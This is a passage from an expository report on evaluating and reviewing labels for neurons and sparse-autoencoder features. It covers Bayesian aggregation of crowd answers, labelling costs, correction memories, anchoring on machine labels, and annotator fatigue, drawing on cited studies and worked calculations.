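The crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, that could produce far more wrong selections than correct ones. If a label fits 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen images and one person checks them all with that error rate, they will correctly select about 8 and wrongly select about 228.

Asking several people helps, but a majority vote ignores how common the concept is and how reliable each person is. Bayes' rule uses both:

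chance that the label fits = F ÷ (F + N)

F is the prior chance that the label fits, multiplied by the chance of getting these answers if it does. N is the prior chance that it doesn't fit, multiplied by the chance of getting the same answers in that case.

Suppose two people judge whether the label "legal language" fits a passage, and the chance that it fits is 50% before they answer. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. Ben, who is right 70% of the time, says no.

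If the label fits, Ana is right and Ben is wrong, so F = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135. If it doesn't, Ana is wrong and Ben is right, so N = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035. The chance that the label fits is therefore 0.135 ÷ 0.170, or about 79%.

A majority vote would be tied. The result also depends on the prior. If only 5% of such passages fit the label, F is 0.0135 and N is 0.0665, so the chance that this passage fits falls to 17%, even though the more reliable person said yes.

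*Beyond Top Activations* assigns all crowdworkers the same error rate, so a yes and a no cancel out. With a 5% prior and three people, two yeses and a no give a 15% chance that the label fits, and three yeses give 66%. A majority vote would record both results as yes. The researchers calculate the correlation from these probabilities without rounding them to yes or no.

The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP's estimate for each one. In simulations, Bayesian aggregation with SigLIP's estimates cut the answers needed per image to about a third. Combining this with importance sampling made the study about 40 times cheaper than random sampling with a majority vote.

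Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that people make mistakes independently. But three people may all make the same mistake if they see the same misleading suggestion or the same ambiguous picture. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, but this did slightly worse than a single rate. They suggest that even nine answers per image may have been too few to estimate separate rates.

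More careful annotators could also reduce the number of answers needed. Agreement among the crowdworkers was low, with a kappa of 0.19 for one image model and 0.27 for the other. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of ten neurons and reached a kappa of 0.77. By Bayes' rule, one answer from a person who is wrong 5% of the time gives as much evidence as between two and three matching answers from people who are wrong 23% of the time.

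### How much accuracy the money buys

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, estimated that two people per image and 90 images would be enough for a reasonably accurate score. The 2026 version used a larger design, but its expected error was larger.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| People per image | 2 | 3 |
| Images per label | 90 | 180 |
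| Cost per label, at $0.004 per answer | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Expected error with the same prior for all images | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error with SigLIP's prior | 12% | 20% |
| Measured error rate of crowdworkers | 13% | 23% |

The expected error is a share of the true correlation, so a 25% error on a correlation of 0.20 is 0.05. The 2025 estimates came from only five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. The 2026 version used ten neurons, with twice as many images for each, and people made more mistakes. The older figures were probably too optimistic, so the newer ones are a better starting point for a team planning a similar study.

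When the budget is small, it is better to collect one or two answers on each of many images. More answers per image become worthwhile with a larger budget.

On a very small budget, it may be better to use a model alone than to ask people. In tests on the ten neurons, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label, or as 100 human answers combined with SigLIP's estimates. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore recommends using the model alone below about 100 answers per label, combining it with people between 100 and 1,000, and using people alone above that. At $0.004 per answer, these thresholds are $0.40 and $4 per label. They would probably be lower for concepts that SigLIP recognises less well than the image categories in these tests.

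Labels would cost more for text than for images if each answer took longer. The crowdworkers needed about 15 seconds for 15 images and earned roughly $12 an hour. At that wage, and at the 14.3 seconds per document that Raghavan and colleagues measured, the 540 answers per label in the 2026 design would cost about $26 before fees, though short passages would take less time than whole documents.

The full crowd study used the 2026 design to compare five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Scoring the 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $2,160; the simpler design would have cost an estimated $90,000. The table shows the average correlation across the two models.

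| Labelling method | Same prior for all images | Prior from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

All the correlations are low. This may be partly due to human error and to neurons that respond to several things, such as one that fired on both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in one of the models had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to fire only on mountain goats.

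Linear Explanations chose each label from a fixed list of concepts and was the only method designed to match the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on top-activating images, which made their labels too specific.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead is uncertain. The method uses SigLIP to find its labels, so a prior from SigLIP may favour it. With the same prior for all images, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was much smaller and not statistically significant in either model. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 doesn't resolve this, because SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same kind.

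The results may also differ for SAE features. The researchers think methods based on language models might do better on these features, because an SAE feature is more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning that shows up in its strongest examples.

### Letting people say how sure they are

So far, each person has had to answer yes or no. A person who can see only part of a bird may want to say that its tail is probably black, and a forced yes would hide that doubt.

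In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues studied what happens when people use doubtful answers to correct concept bottleneck models and similar classifiers.

Collins and colleagues started with a set of bird photographs whose original annotators had marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A model needs numbers to use these answers, but nobody had recorded what number "probably" stood for. The researchers tried several values and found that the choice sometimes greatly affected how well the model identified the species.

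A single word like "probably" also doesn't show which answers a person is unsure about. Someone who answers "probably" about a beak's shape may be undecided between dagger-shaped and pointed but certain that it isn't round. Treating that person as unsure about every shape could make the corrections much less useful.

The researchers then collected more detailed answers from 89 people online. Each person saw two birds and answered questions about 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, which produced 4,984 answers. They selected the options they considered plausible and dragged a bar to give each one a probability. If a wing was hidden, for instance, someone could put 60% on black and 40% on brown.

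Most people's probabilities matched the recorded labels reasonably well, but much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as giving purple a probability of zero. People tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common answers. They may have been saving effort by leaving out less likely options and rounding up. The recorded labels were averages for each species, so a person who was rightly unsure about a hidden wing could also look badly calibrated.

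The models handled these answers poorly. Some human answers turned a correct species prediction into a wrong one, even when the researchers used the true labels to choose the concepts that would help most. Training on uncertain labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In simulations, training with too much uncertainty also made the models worse.

Part of the problem may be that a correction replaces the model's estimate. If a model is rightly 95% sure that a wing is black and a person who can barely see it says 60%, replacing the estimate throws away good information. One could instead treat the person's answer as additional evidence and update the estimate with Bayes' rule. Collins and colleagues likewise argue that a model should learn when to trust a human correction.

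A team reviewing features could include some questions with known answers to measure how often each annotator's "probably" answers are right. If an annotator's are right 70% of the time, the team can give them the same weight in Bayes' rule as Ben's answers. This avoids asking for an exact percentage on every question, which takes people substantially longer than a plain answer. But to get known answers for feature names, the team usually needs several careful people to examine a small set of features first.

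### Using a correction more than once

Correcting a value normally affects a single input, even when the model makes the same mistake on many others. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduced CB2M, a concept bottleneck model with an added memory that lets it reuse corrections.

When a person corrects the model's concept values for an input, CB2M stores the corrected values with the input's encoding, a list of numbers from inside the model. For each new input, it finds the closest stored encoding. If the distance is below a set limit, it applies the stored correction before predicting the class. The limit was the largest one that didn't reduce the model's accuracy on data with known answers.

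The tests of CB2M used birds and handwritten digits, with the true concept values in place of human corrections. For the birds, CB2M stored corrections for one set of photographs, and the model was then tested on altered copies of them, with changes such as blur or different colours. For the digits, the concept was the digit itself and the class was odd or even. In one test, the training data contained very few nines. In another, the digits had colours that misled the model. The last test used a model trained on handwritten digits to classify photographs of house numbers.

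| Test | Original accuracy | With reused corrections | After further training on the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |
| House numbers | 51.0% | 57.3% | Not reported |

Reusing stored corrections helped in every test, but further training worked better for the birds and much better for the coloured digits. The bird test favoured reuse, because every new photograph was a copy of one the model had already seen. However, reuse needs no retraining, and a person can inspect the stored corrections and delete a bad one.

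CB2M is useful when a model keeps making the same kind of mistake. Its gains came from a small share of the inputs. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from 20% to 86% where CB2M reused a correction, but it missed 73% of the model's mistakes. On the birds, it missed 87%. On ordinary handwritten digits, where the few remaining mistakes had little in common, it found no corrections to reuse.

The memory can also help choose which inputs to show a person, by finding new ones similar to past mistakes. On the coloured digits, it ranked a mistake above a correct prediction 83% of the time, compared with 66% for a rule based on the model's confidence. On the ordinary bird photographs, the two methods were almost equal, at 85% and 84%.

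A stored correction can do harm when it is applied to the wrong input. CB2M applied corrections to 0.8% of the birds and 3.2% of the coloured digits that the model had already classified correctly. Suppose the team with the contract summariser stored the parent's correction, which turned feature 20,417 down for a joke contract. A real tenancy agreement written in a friendly tone might have a similar encoding and so receive the same correction, and its summary could then omit terms the tenant needs to know.

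Wrong answers are a separate risk that the tests didn't measure, because all the stored corrections were right. CB2M copies the correction from the single closest match, so one bad entry can affect every input near it. Steinmann and colleagues warn that a malicious user could add such entries, and suggest combining several similar corrections to make the method more robust.

Another safeguard would be to get a second opinion before storing a correction. If two people work independently, each is wrong 23% of the time, and the prior is 50%, a matching second answer raises the chance that the correction is right from 77% to 92%. The second answer may not be worth collecting for a correction that affects one summary, but it could be for one that the system will apply to hundreds.

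## Anchoring on machine labels

A second opinion on a feature adds less information when reviewers are shown a machine label, because they all see the same suggestion before forming a view.

Anchoring is the tendency of people to shift their judgement towards an answer they have been shown. In a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts that their estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A machine label describes the feature under review and is often partly right, so people have much better reason to follow it than to follow the wheel.

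An annotator who sees the machine label "legal language" above the contract clauses that activate feature 20,417 is likely to check only whether the label fits. Without the label, the annotator would have to work out what the clauses have in common, and might notice that each one places an obligation on someone or gives them permission to do something.

One set of examples can support several labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature with the machine label "AI self-disclaimer". Other language models, shown the feature's strongest examples but not that label, labelled it introspective reflection, although half of the sampled passages opened with a disclaimer. A person who saw the original label first would probably have spotted the disclaimers and approved the label. This is a guess about one feature, since no people took part in the study.

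### Reviewing GPT-4's labels

The most detailed measurement comes from text annotation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers (350 in the published version). The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people annotated each quote by selecting whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus".

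The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen for each quote. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third as highlighted answers in the form itself. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three groups that saw suggestions.

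| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the highlighted answers, which people had to undo if they disagreed. Suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a somewhat weaker effect, and 65% of its labels won a majority.

The suggestions didn't make people faster. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with a list, and 66 seconds with highlighted answers. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which accounts for some of the difference. But highlighted answers would have saved time only if that one rating took more than 12 seconds per quote.

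People who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, but they did no better than the control group on test questions with a widely agreed answer. Schroeder and colleagues take some comfort in this, because it also means that people hadn't stopped reading the quotes. Anchoring evidently doesn't require carelessness, since a reader can consider a quote, find the suggested theme defensible, and accept it.

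### Why agreement stops being evidence

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list, although GPT-4's answers were the same both times. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

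The conclusions someone might draw from the labels also changed. People working alone found 4 quotes in which the speaker based a vaccine decision on data. With suggestions, they found 19, which moved this theme from the least common personal motive to joint second.

The control group's labels aren't ground truth either, because the themes are open to interpretation and crowdworkers agreed only modestly about many of them. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people had overlooked, in which case some of the changes were improvements. Agreement rises whether people adopt a good suggestion or a bad one, so a team can't tell from the rise alone whether the labels got better.

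Machine labels can also inflate agreement among annotators. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with the model's labels and, as a result, with each other. A high kappa for feature names may therefore reflect the machine labels' influence on the annotators.

In an invented example, five annotators review a wrong label, and each would approve it 10% of the time after thinking it over. A majority would approve it less than 1% of the time. If each person instead accepts whatever is on the screen half the time, each approves the wrong label with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and a majority does so 59% of the time. Adding more annotators would make this worse, because each one is more likely to be wrong than right. Bayes' rule doesn't help unless the calculation accounts for the fact that the annotators all saw the same suggestion.

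A machine judge used as a second reviewer can also be biased by seeing the label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showing GPT-4.1 an earlier wrong label raised the share of errors that persisted from 65.8% to 81.5%.

### Experts, novices and enthusiasts

Machine suggestions can sway experts too, even though experts have more reason than crowdworkers to trust their own view of a subject. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts who worked on lists of topics with and without suggestions from a language model. Their agreement with the model was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The model had also missed five topics, and an expert who starts from its list may never look for them.

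Suggestions made these experts 133.5% faster but saved Schroeder's crowdworkers no time. The experts had the slow job of drawing up topics from nothing, while the crowdworkers were ticking themes on a fixed list, which is already quick. Naming a feature is more like the experts' task, so machine labels could save reviewers a lot of time, but four people are too few to show how much.

A larger study of experts found a smaller anchoring effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool flagged the findings it rated likely. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their diagnosis. Those who saw the output from the start reported flagged findings 71% of the time, compared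 with 65% for those who made a diagnosis first.

The difference nearly vanished for findings that need urgent care (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists were more careful with them. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The difference was also larger for difficult findings. The figures were 73% and 64% where radiologists often disagree, but there was almost no difference where they usually agree. This is a problem for any selection rule that favours doubtful labels, because the rule may send people to the features on which a suggestion is more likely to sway them.

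*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes an active learning experiment in which subject knowledge mattered. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only facts about the person, such as occupation and marital status. Another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of how much each fact had contributed to it. Everyone first answered 20 practice questions, which were used to measure how well they knew the task.

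Showing the chart with the prediction, rather than the prediction alone, led people who had done well during practice to give more accurate labels and those who had done badly to give less accurate ones. A larger share of the predictions that the weaker performers agreed with were also wrong. These results need repeating, because each group had only 12 people and the result for wrong agreement was right at the usual threshold of significance. The labels from all three groups improved the model by about the same amount.

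Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who know the subject can use a chart to spot faulty reasoning, while others see it as support for the answer. Top-activating examples could work the same way for a feature's label. A lawyer may notice that ten passages labeled "legal language" are all contract terms, which makes the label too broad, while another annotator may think the same passages confirm it.

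Attitudes to AI matter too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong on purpose. People who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, so a few bad labels at the start may not be enough to make reviewers more careful.

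### How often a label has to be right

Following a suggestion is sensible when it is better than one's own judgement. Bogani and colleagues' participants classified more emails correctly when they saw predictions from a model that was right about 80% of them. Ghai and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled more accurately when they only had to confirm or reject a system's prediction.

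We can estimate both sides of the trade-off from the X-ray study. The accuracy figures below are for findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the recorded answers are most reliable.

| | Saw the AI's output from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the output at once gained 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gain outweighs the loss when

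2q > 4(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above two-thirds. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so showing its output early was worthwhile on average. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, and the threshold would vary between tasks.

Experts may approve well under two-thirds of the features a machine selects. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for SAE features that control how strongly a language model expresses a personality trait, such as extraversion. An LLM judge and a panel of three psychologists independently assessed 723 candidates by reading what the model under study wrote with each feature turned up or down. The LLM judge kept 286 features and the psychologists kept 138. They had 103 in common, so the psychologists approved only 36% of the LLM judge's selections.

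Those judgements were independent, so they weren't subject to anchoring. But in the final workflow, a psychologist audits the language model's verdicts and sends uncertain cases to a panel of three. If the psychologist finds a wrong verdict plausible, they won't be uncertain about it, so the panel may never see the cases where anchoring did the most harm.

### Correcting for approval without thought

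A team can estimate how far anchoring has inflated its approval rate by planting some labels that it knows to be wrong. The following calculation is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that annotators accept a share a of labels without thought and judge the rest correctly, and that a share p of the labels is correct. The approval rate is then

approval = a + (1 − a)p

If a is 0.5 and p is 0.6, annotators approve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the labels, although only 60% are correct. For a set of labels that are all wrong, p is zero and the approval rate is simply a. The approval rate for planted labels therefore reveals a, and rearranging the formula gives

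p = (approval − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which recovers the true share.

The precision of the estimate depends on how precisely a is measured. With 50 planted labels, of which annotators approve 25, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 36% to 64%, and the corresponding values of p run from 69% down to 44%. With 200 planted labels, half of them approved, the range for p narrows to between about 53% and 65%. A small team may not be able to plant enough labels for a precise correction, but even 50 would be enough to show that an 80% approval rate overstates p.

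The formula assumes that people who think about a label always judge it correctly. A team can drop this assumption by also including some labels that it knows to be right. If annotators approve a share r of the known correct labels and a share w of the planted wrong ones, then

p = (approval − w) ÷ (r − w)

If r is 90%, w is 50% and the overall approval rate is 74%, then p is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 60%. This version works whether people approve wrong labels because of anchoring, inattention or poor judgement.

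Both versions assume that annotators can't tell planted labels from ordinary ones, and that the planted mistakes are as hard to catch as the real ones. The second assumption can fail badly, as Beck and colleagues' results show. Their participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained something like a mistyped digit, and 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when noticing the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

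Suppose that 60% of a team's labels are right and the rest are conceptual errors. If annotators approve all of the right labels and 69% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.69, or about 88%. If the planted errors are as obvious as mistyped digits, annotators approve only 18% of them, and the formula gives an estimate of 85% correct instead of 60%. In the opposite case, with subtle planted errors and obvious real ones, the estimate falls below zero, so the team can at least tell that something is wrong.

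Planting real machine labels that careful reviewers have already rejected, such as "legal language" for feature 20,417, would be a fairer test than swapping the labels of two features. Swapping is easiest, but anyone would notice "baseball" above ten contract clauses. The team would need to keep the planted labels out of the dictionary afterwards. The check measures anchoring but doesn't prevent it, and it uses a tenth of the budget if one query in ten has a planted label.

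### Judging first

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to hide the label until the annotator has answered. In the X-ray study, this made radiologists less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Those who judged first also took about as long, averaging 191 seconds per X-ray compared with 189 for those who saw the AI's output from the start, but individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

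But once the radiologists had made a diagnosis, they were in effect anchored to it and hardly ever changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they ignored a good deal of useful advice. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did.

A third party can instead settle disagreements between the annotator and the model. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, which labels short texts in 11 languages by what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators worked without seeing any model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and a language model disagreed, plus a random sample of other cases, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

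Gao and colleagues chose this design to reduce anchoring but didn't compare it with another, so they can't say how much it helped. A language model had also helped refine the written guidelines, with experts checking its suggestions. Annotators could therefore have picked up the model's criteria for "adult" without seeing any of its labels.

Research on decisions made with AI advice gives mixed support for making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on AI more dependably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three similar measures failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), stricter measures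 have led to better decisions but made systems less pleasant to use.

Judging before seeing the machine label would take more effort for features than it did for X-rays. The radiologists had a fixed list of findings to go through either way, while an annotator who can't see a label has to come up with a name. A team could reserve this step for the features that matter most, or ask for only a few rough words before revealing the machine label. A rough answer would still show whether the person had seen anything like "legal language" in the examples.

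### Rival labels, confidence and easier rejections

Choosing among several labels takes an annotator less time than writing one. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that alternative ideas might reduce anchoring on a single suggestion, but they didn't test this. The main advantage would be that no label is the default. If four labels appear in random order, a person who picks without thinking chooses the machine's top-ranked label only a quarter of the time, whereas they always approve a label shown alone.

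Generating three more machine labels for each feature costs almost nothing, but it gives the annotator more to read, and four labels from one model may all repeat the same mistake. The labels should therefore come from different examples or different models, and the list should include a "none of these" option.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose displaying the model's confidence. The X-ray study gives some reason to doubt this proposal, because its radiologists could always see the model's percentage for each finding as well as the flag that appeared at 60%. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share of findings reported jumped from 20% just below that threshold to 48% just above it. The model's percentages were almost the same on either side, so the flag must have influenced the radiologists.

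The radiologists who judged first also show a jump, from 25% to 40%. They made nearly all their diagnoses before seeing any flags, so the jump probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The flag's effect is therefore closer to 13 percentage points than to 28. Showing a percentage without a flag might have worked better, but Fogliato and colleagues didn't try it.

The annotator's own confidence may be a better guide to which approvals need a second check. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels from a language model misled crowdworkers judging whether statements were true. But the workers reported less confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model. Asking "how sure are you?" after each approval would take a few seconds, and the team could send the least confident approvals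 to someone who hasn't seen the label.

A form can also make rejecting a label easier. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A rejected feature label usually has to be replaced too, and thinking of a new name is harder than copying a number from a table. One annotator could reject labels and another could write the replacements, so that rejecting a label doesn't create extra work for the person who rejects it. However, the second annotator would have to read the examples again.

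### What is known about feature labels

None of these anchoring experiments used features from inside a model. In some studies, people have judged machine labels for SAE features, but no group worked without the labels, so these studies can't measure anchoring.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible a system's interpretations of 40 features were. They agreed on whether the interpretation was acceptable for 92.5% of the features. One researcher's verdicts matched the system's own score on 38 features, and the other's on 37. They couldn't see the scores or each other's ratings, and the sample deliberately included features with low scores, so they were clearly not approving everything. But both read the interpretation before judging it, and they might have agreed less if each had first written their own.

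Reviewers can avoid this problem by predicting which passages will activate a feature instead of saying whether its label seems right. In *C²R* (2026), three people did this for 30 SAE features. Their predictions matched those of a machine judge 97.3% of the time, though the correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74. Many of the matches may have been easy, since a passage about cooking obviously doesn't fit a label about contracts.

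Being swayed by the label does no harm when the task is to predict activations from it. An annotator who trusts the label "legal language" will predict that a court judgment activates feature 20,417, and the recorded activation of zero will show that the label is wrong. The crowdworkers in *Beyond Top Activations* did much the same task when they picked out images that fitted a label without seeing how the neuron had responded. But each person in the *C²R* study made 15 predictions per feature, whereas approving a label takes one answer. A team without time to do this for every feature could reserve it for labels that people have approved and that many later investigations will rely on.

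Measuring anchoring on feature labels directly wouldn't take a large study. Researchers could choose features whose names a careful panel has already agreed on, and give annotators a machine label for each, with some labels known to be wrong. Half the annotators would see the label from the start, and the rest would see it only after writing their own short description. If the delay cut approval of wrong labels from 50% to 35%, about 170 independent judgements of wrong labels in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The study should also include correct labels and record the time taken, since delaying the label could lead people to reject good names or slow them down.

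## Fatigue, pace and repetition

Anchoring can distort an annotator's first answer, while the problems people tend to call fatigue develop over hours or weeks of similar queries. An annotator may keep trying but make more mistakes, stop thinking and approve labels out of habit, or give up and leave. A break might help an annotator who is making mistakes, but it won't bring back one who has left for better-paid work. People can also give up without leaving, like the many users of concept bottleneck models who never corrected a concept.

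Researchers have studied these problems in people who label pictures, tweets and medical images, or who search for letters on a screen. None of the evidence below comes from people reviewing features inside a model.

### Crowdworkers over several months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed crowdworkers through three large labelling projects lasting three to nine months. The workers described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about pictures, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers focused on workers who completed at least 100 tasks of three or four minutes each. They judged the accuracy of the descriptions and the written questions and answers by a majority vote of other workers, and the accuracy of the checks by whether they agreed with the majority.

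| Task | Long-term workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers who checked answers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4.

Workers showed some signs of thinking less as time went on. They repeated themselves more, and about 7% of those describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions ended up using phrases that would suit almost any picture. The accuracy figures didn't reveal this because the phrases were true. An annotator who names every feature "text on various subjects" would be hard to catch for the same reason.

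Hata and colleagues compared the beginning and end of each worker's whole time on a project, so someone who made more mistakes late in the evening but recovered by morning would look stable. The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired.

In a separate experiment, 1,134 workers checked picture descriptions, some of which had known answers. To have their work accepted, some workers needed to get 96% of the recent known answers right, while others needed only 70%. Half of the workers could see their score and the required one. Average scores were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so the stricter requirement didn't make people more accurate. It did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

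A worker's accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end well, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a guess based on the average worker. But those five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, so a team would learn much less from an annotator's first five features.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, judge whether tweets were positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After some training, each student labelled every tweet in seven batches of about 500. Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

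The students' average run of identical labels also rose from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

Long runs can also have an innocent cause, because they depend on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, then

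average run = 1 ÷ (1 − sum of the squared share of each label)

In the finished data set, about 43% of tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. The late runs were only a little longer, and a batch with more neutral tweets could have produced them without any loss of attention.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when an annotator's average run of identical answers exceeds 1.8. That threshold wouldn't suit feature review. If 90% of machine labels are right, an annotator who judges every one correctly will have runs averaging 5.6. A team would have to compare each annotator's average run with the length expected from the mix of right and wrong labels.

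The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the students agreed just as often on tweets they had labelled quickly, so speed did not help identify poor work. The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers therefore recommend that all labellers finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours.

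The delay itself may not have caused the disagreement. Delays were short in the early batches and long in the later ones, which overlapped with tests and coursework deadlines, so anything else that changed over those weeks could be responsible. Three people who reach the same tweet within a minute of each other may also be sitting together, and even a little conversation would raise agreement.

### Why one group stayed steady

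Self-selection probably explains part of the difference. The people who described pictures could leave if they disliked the work, and only 657 of the 2,674 reached 100 tasks. Each student had to label the whole set, so students who lost interest still contributed labels.

The tasks also differed. Whether a zebra in a picture has stripes doesn't depend on the day, but a person's line between a negative tweet and a neutral one can shift. Most of the students' disagreements were about that line. If three people's ideas of "negative" move apart, they agree less even when each is as careful as before.

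Pay may have mattered as well. The crowdworkers were paid per task, earning about $6 an hour, and risked having work rejected, while the students received the university's hourly rate. Neither study varied the pay, so its effect is unknown. The tweet study had only three students, too few to establish what most annotators would do. The small sample can't account for such a large fall in agreement, but another three students might not have shown the same fall.

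Reviewing features is more like labelling the tweets. A small team does the work and can't easily replace a lawyer who loses interest, and many decisions depend on where a category ends, such as whether a gym's rules count as "legal language". The crowdworkers' steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that feature reviewers would stay consistent.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

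People may miss rare targets because they see them less clearly, or because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

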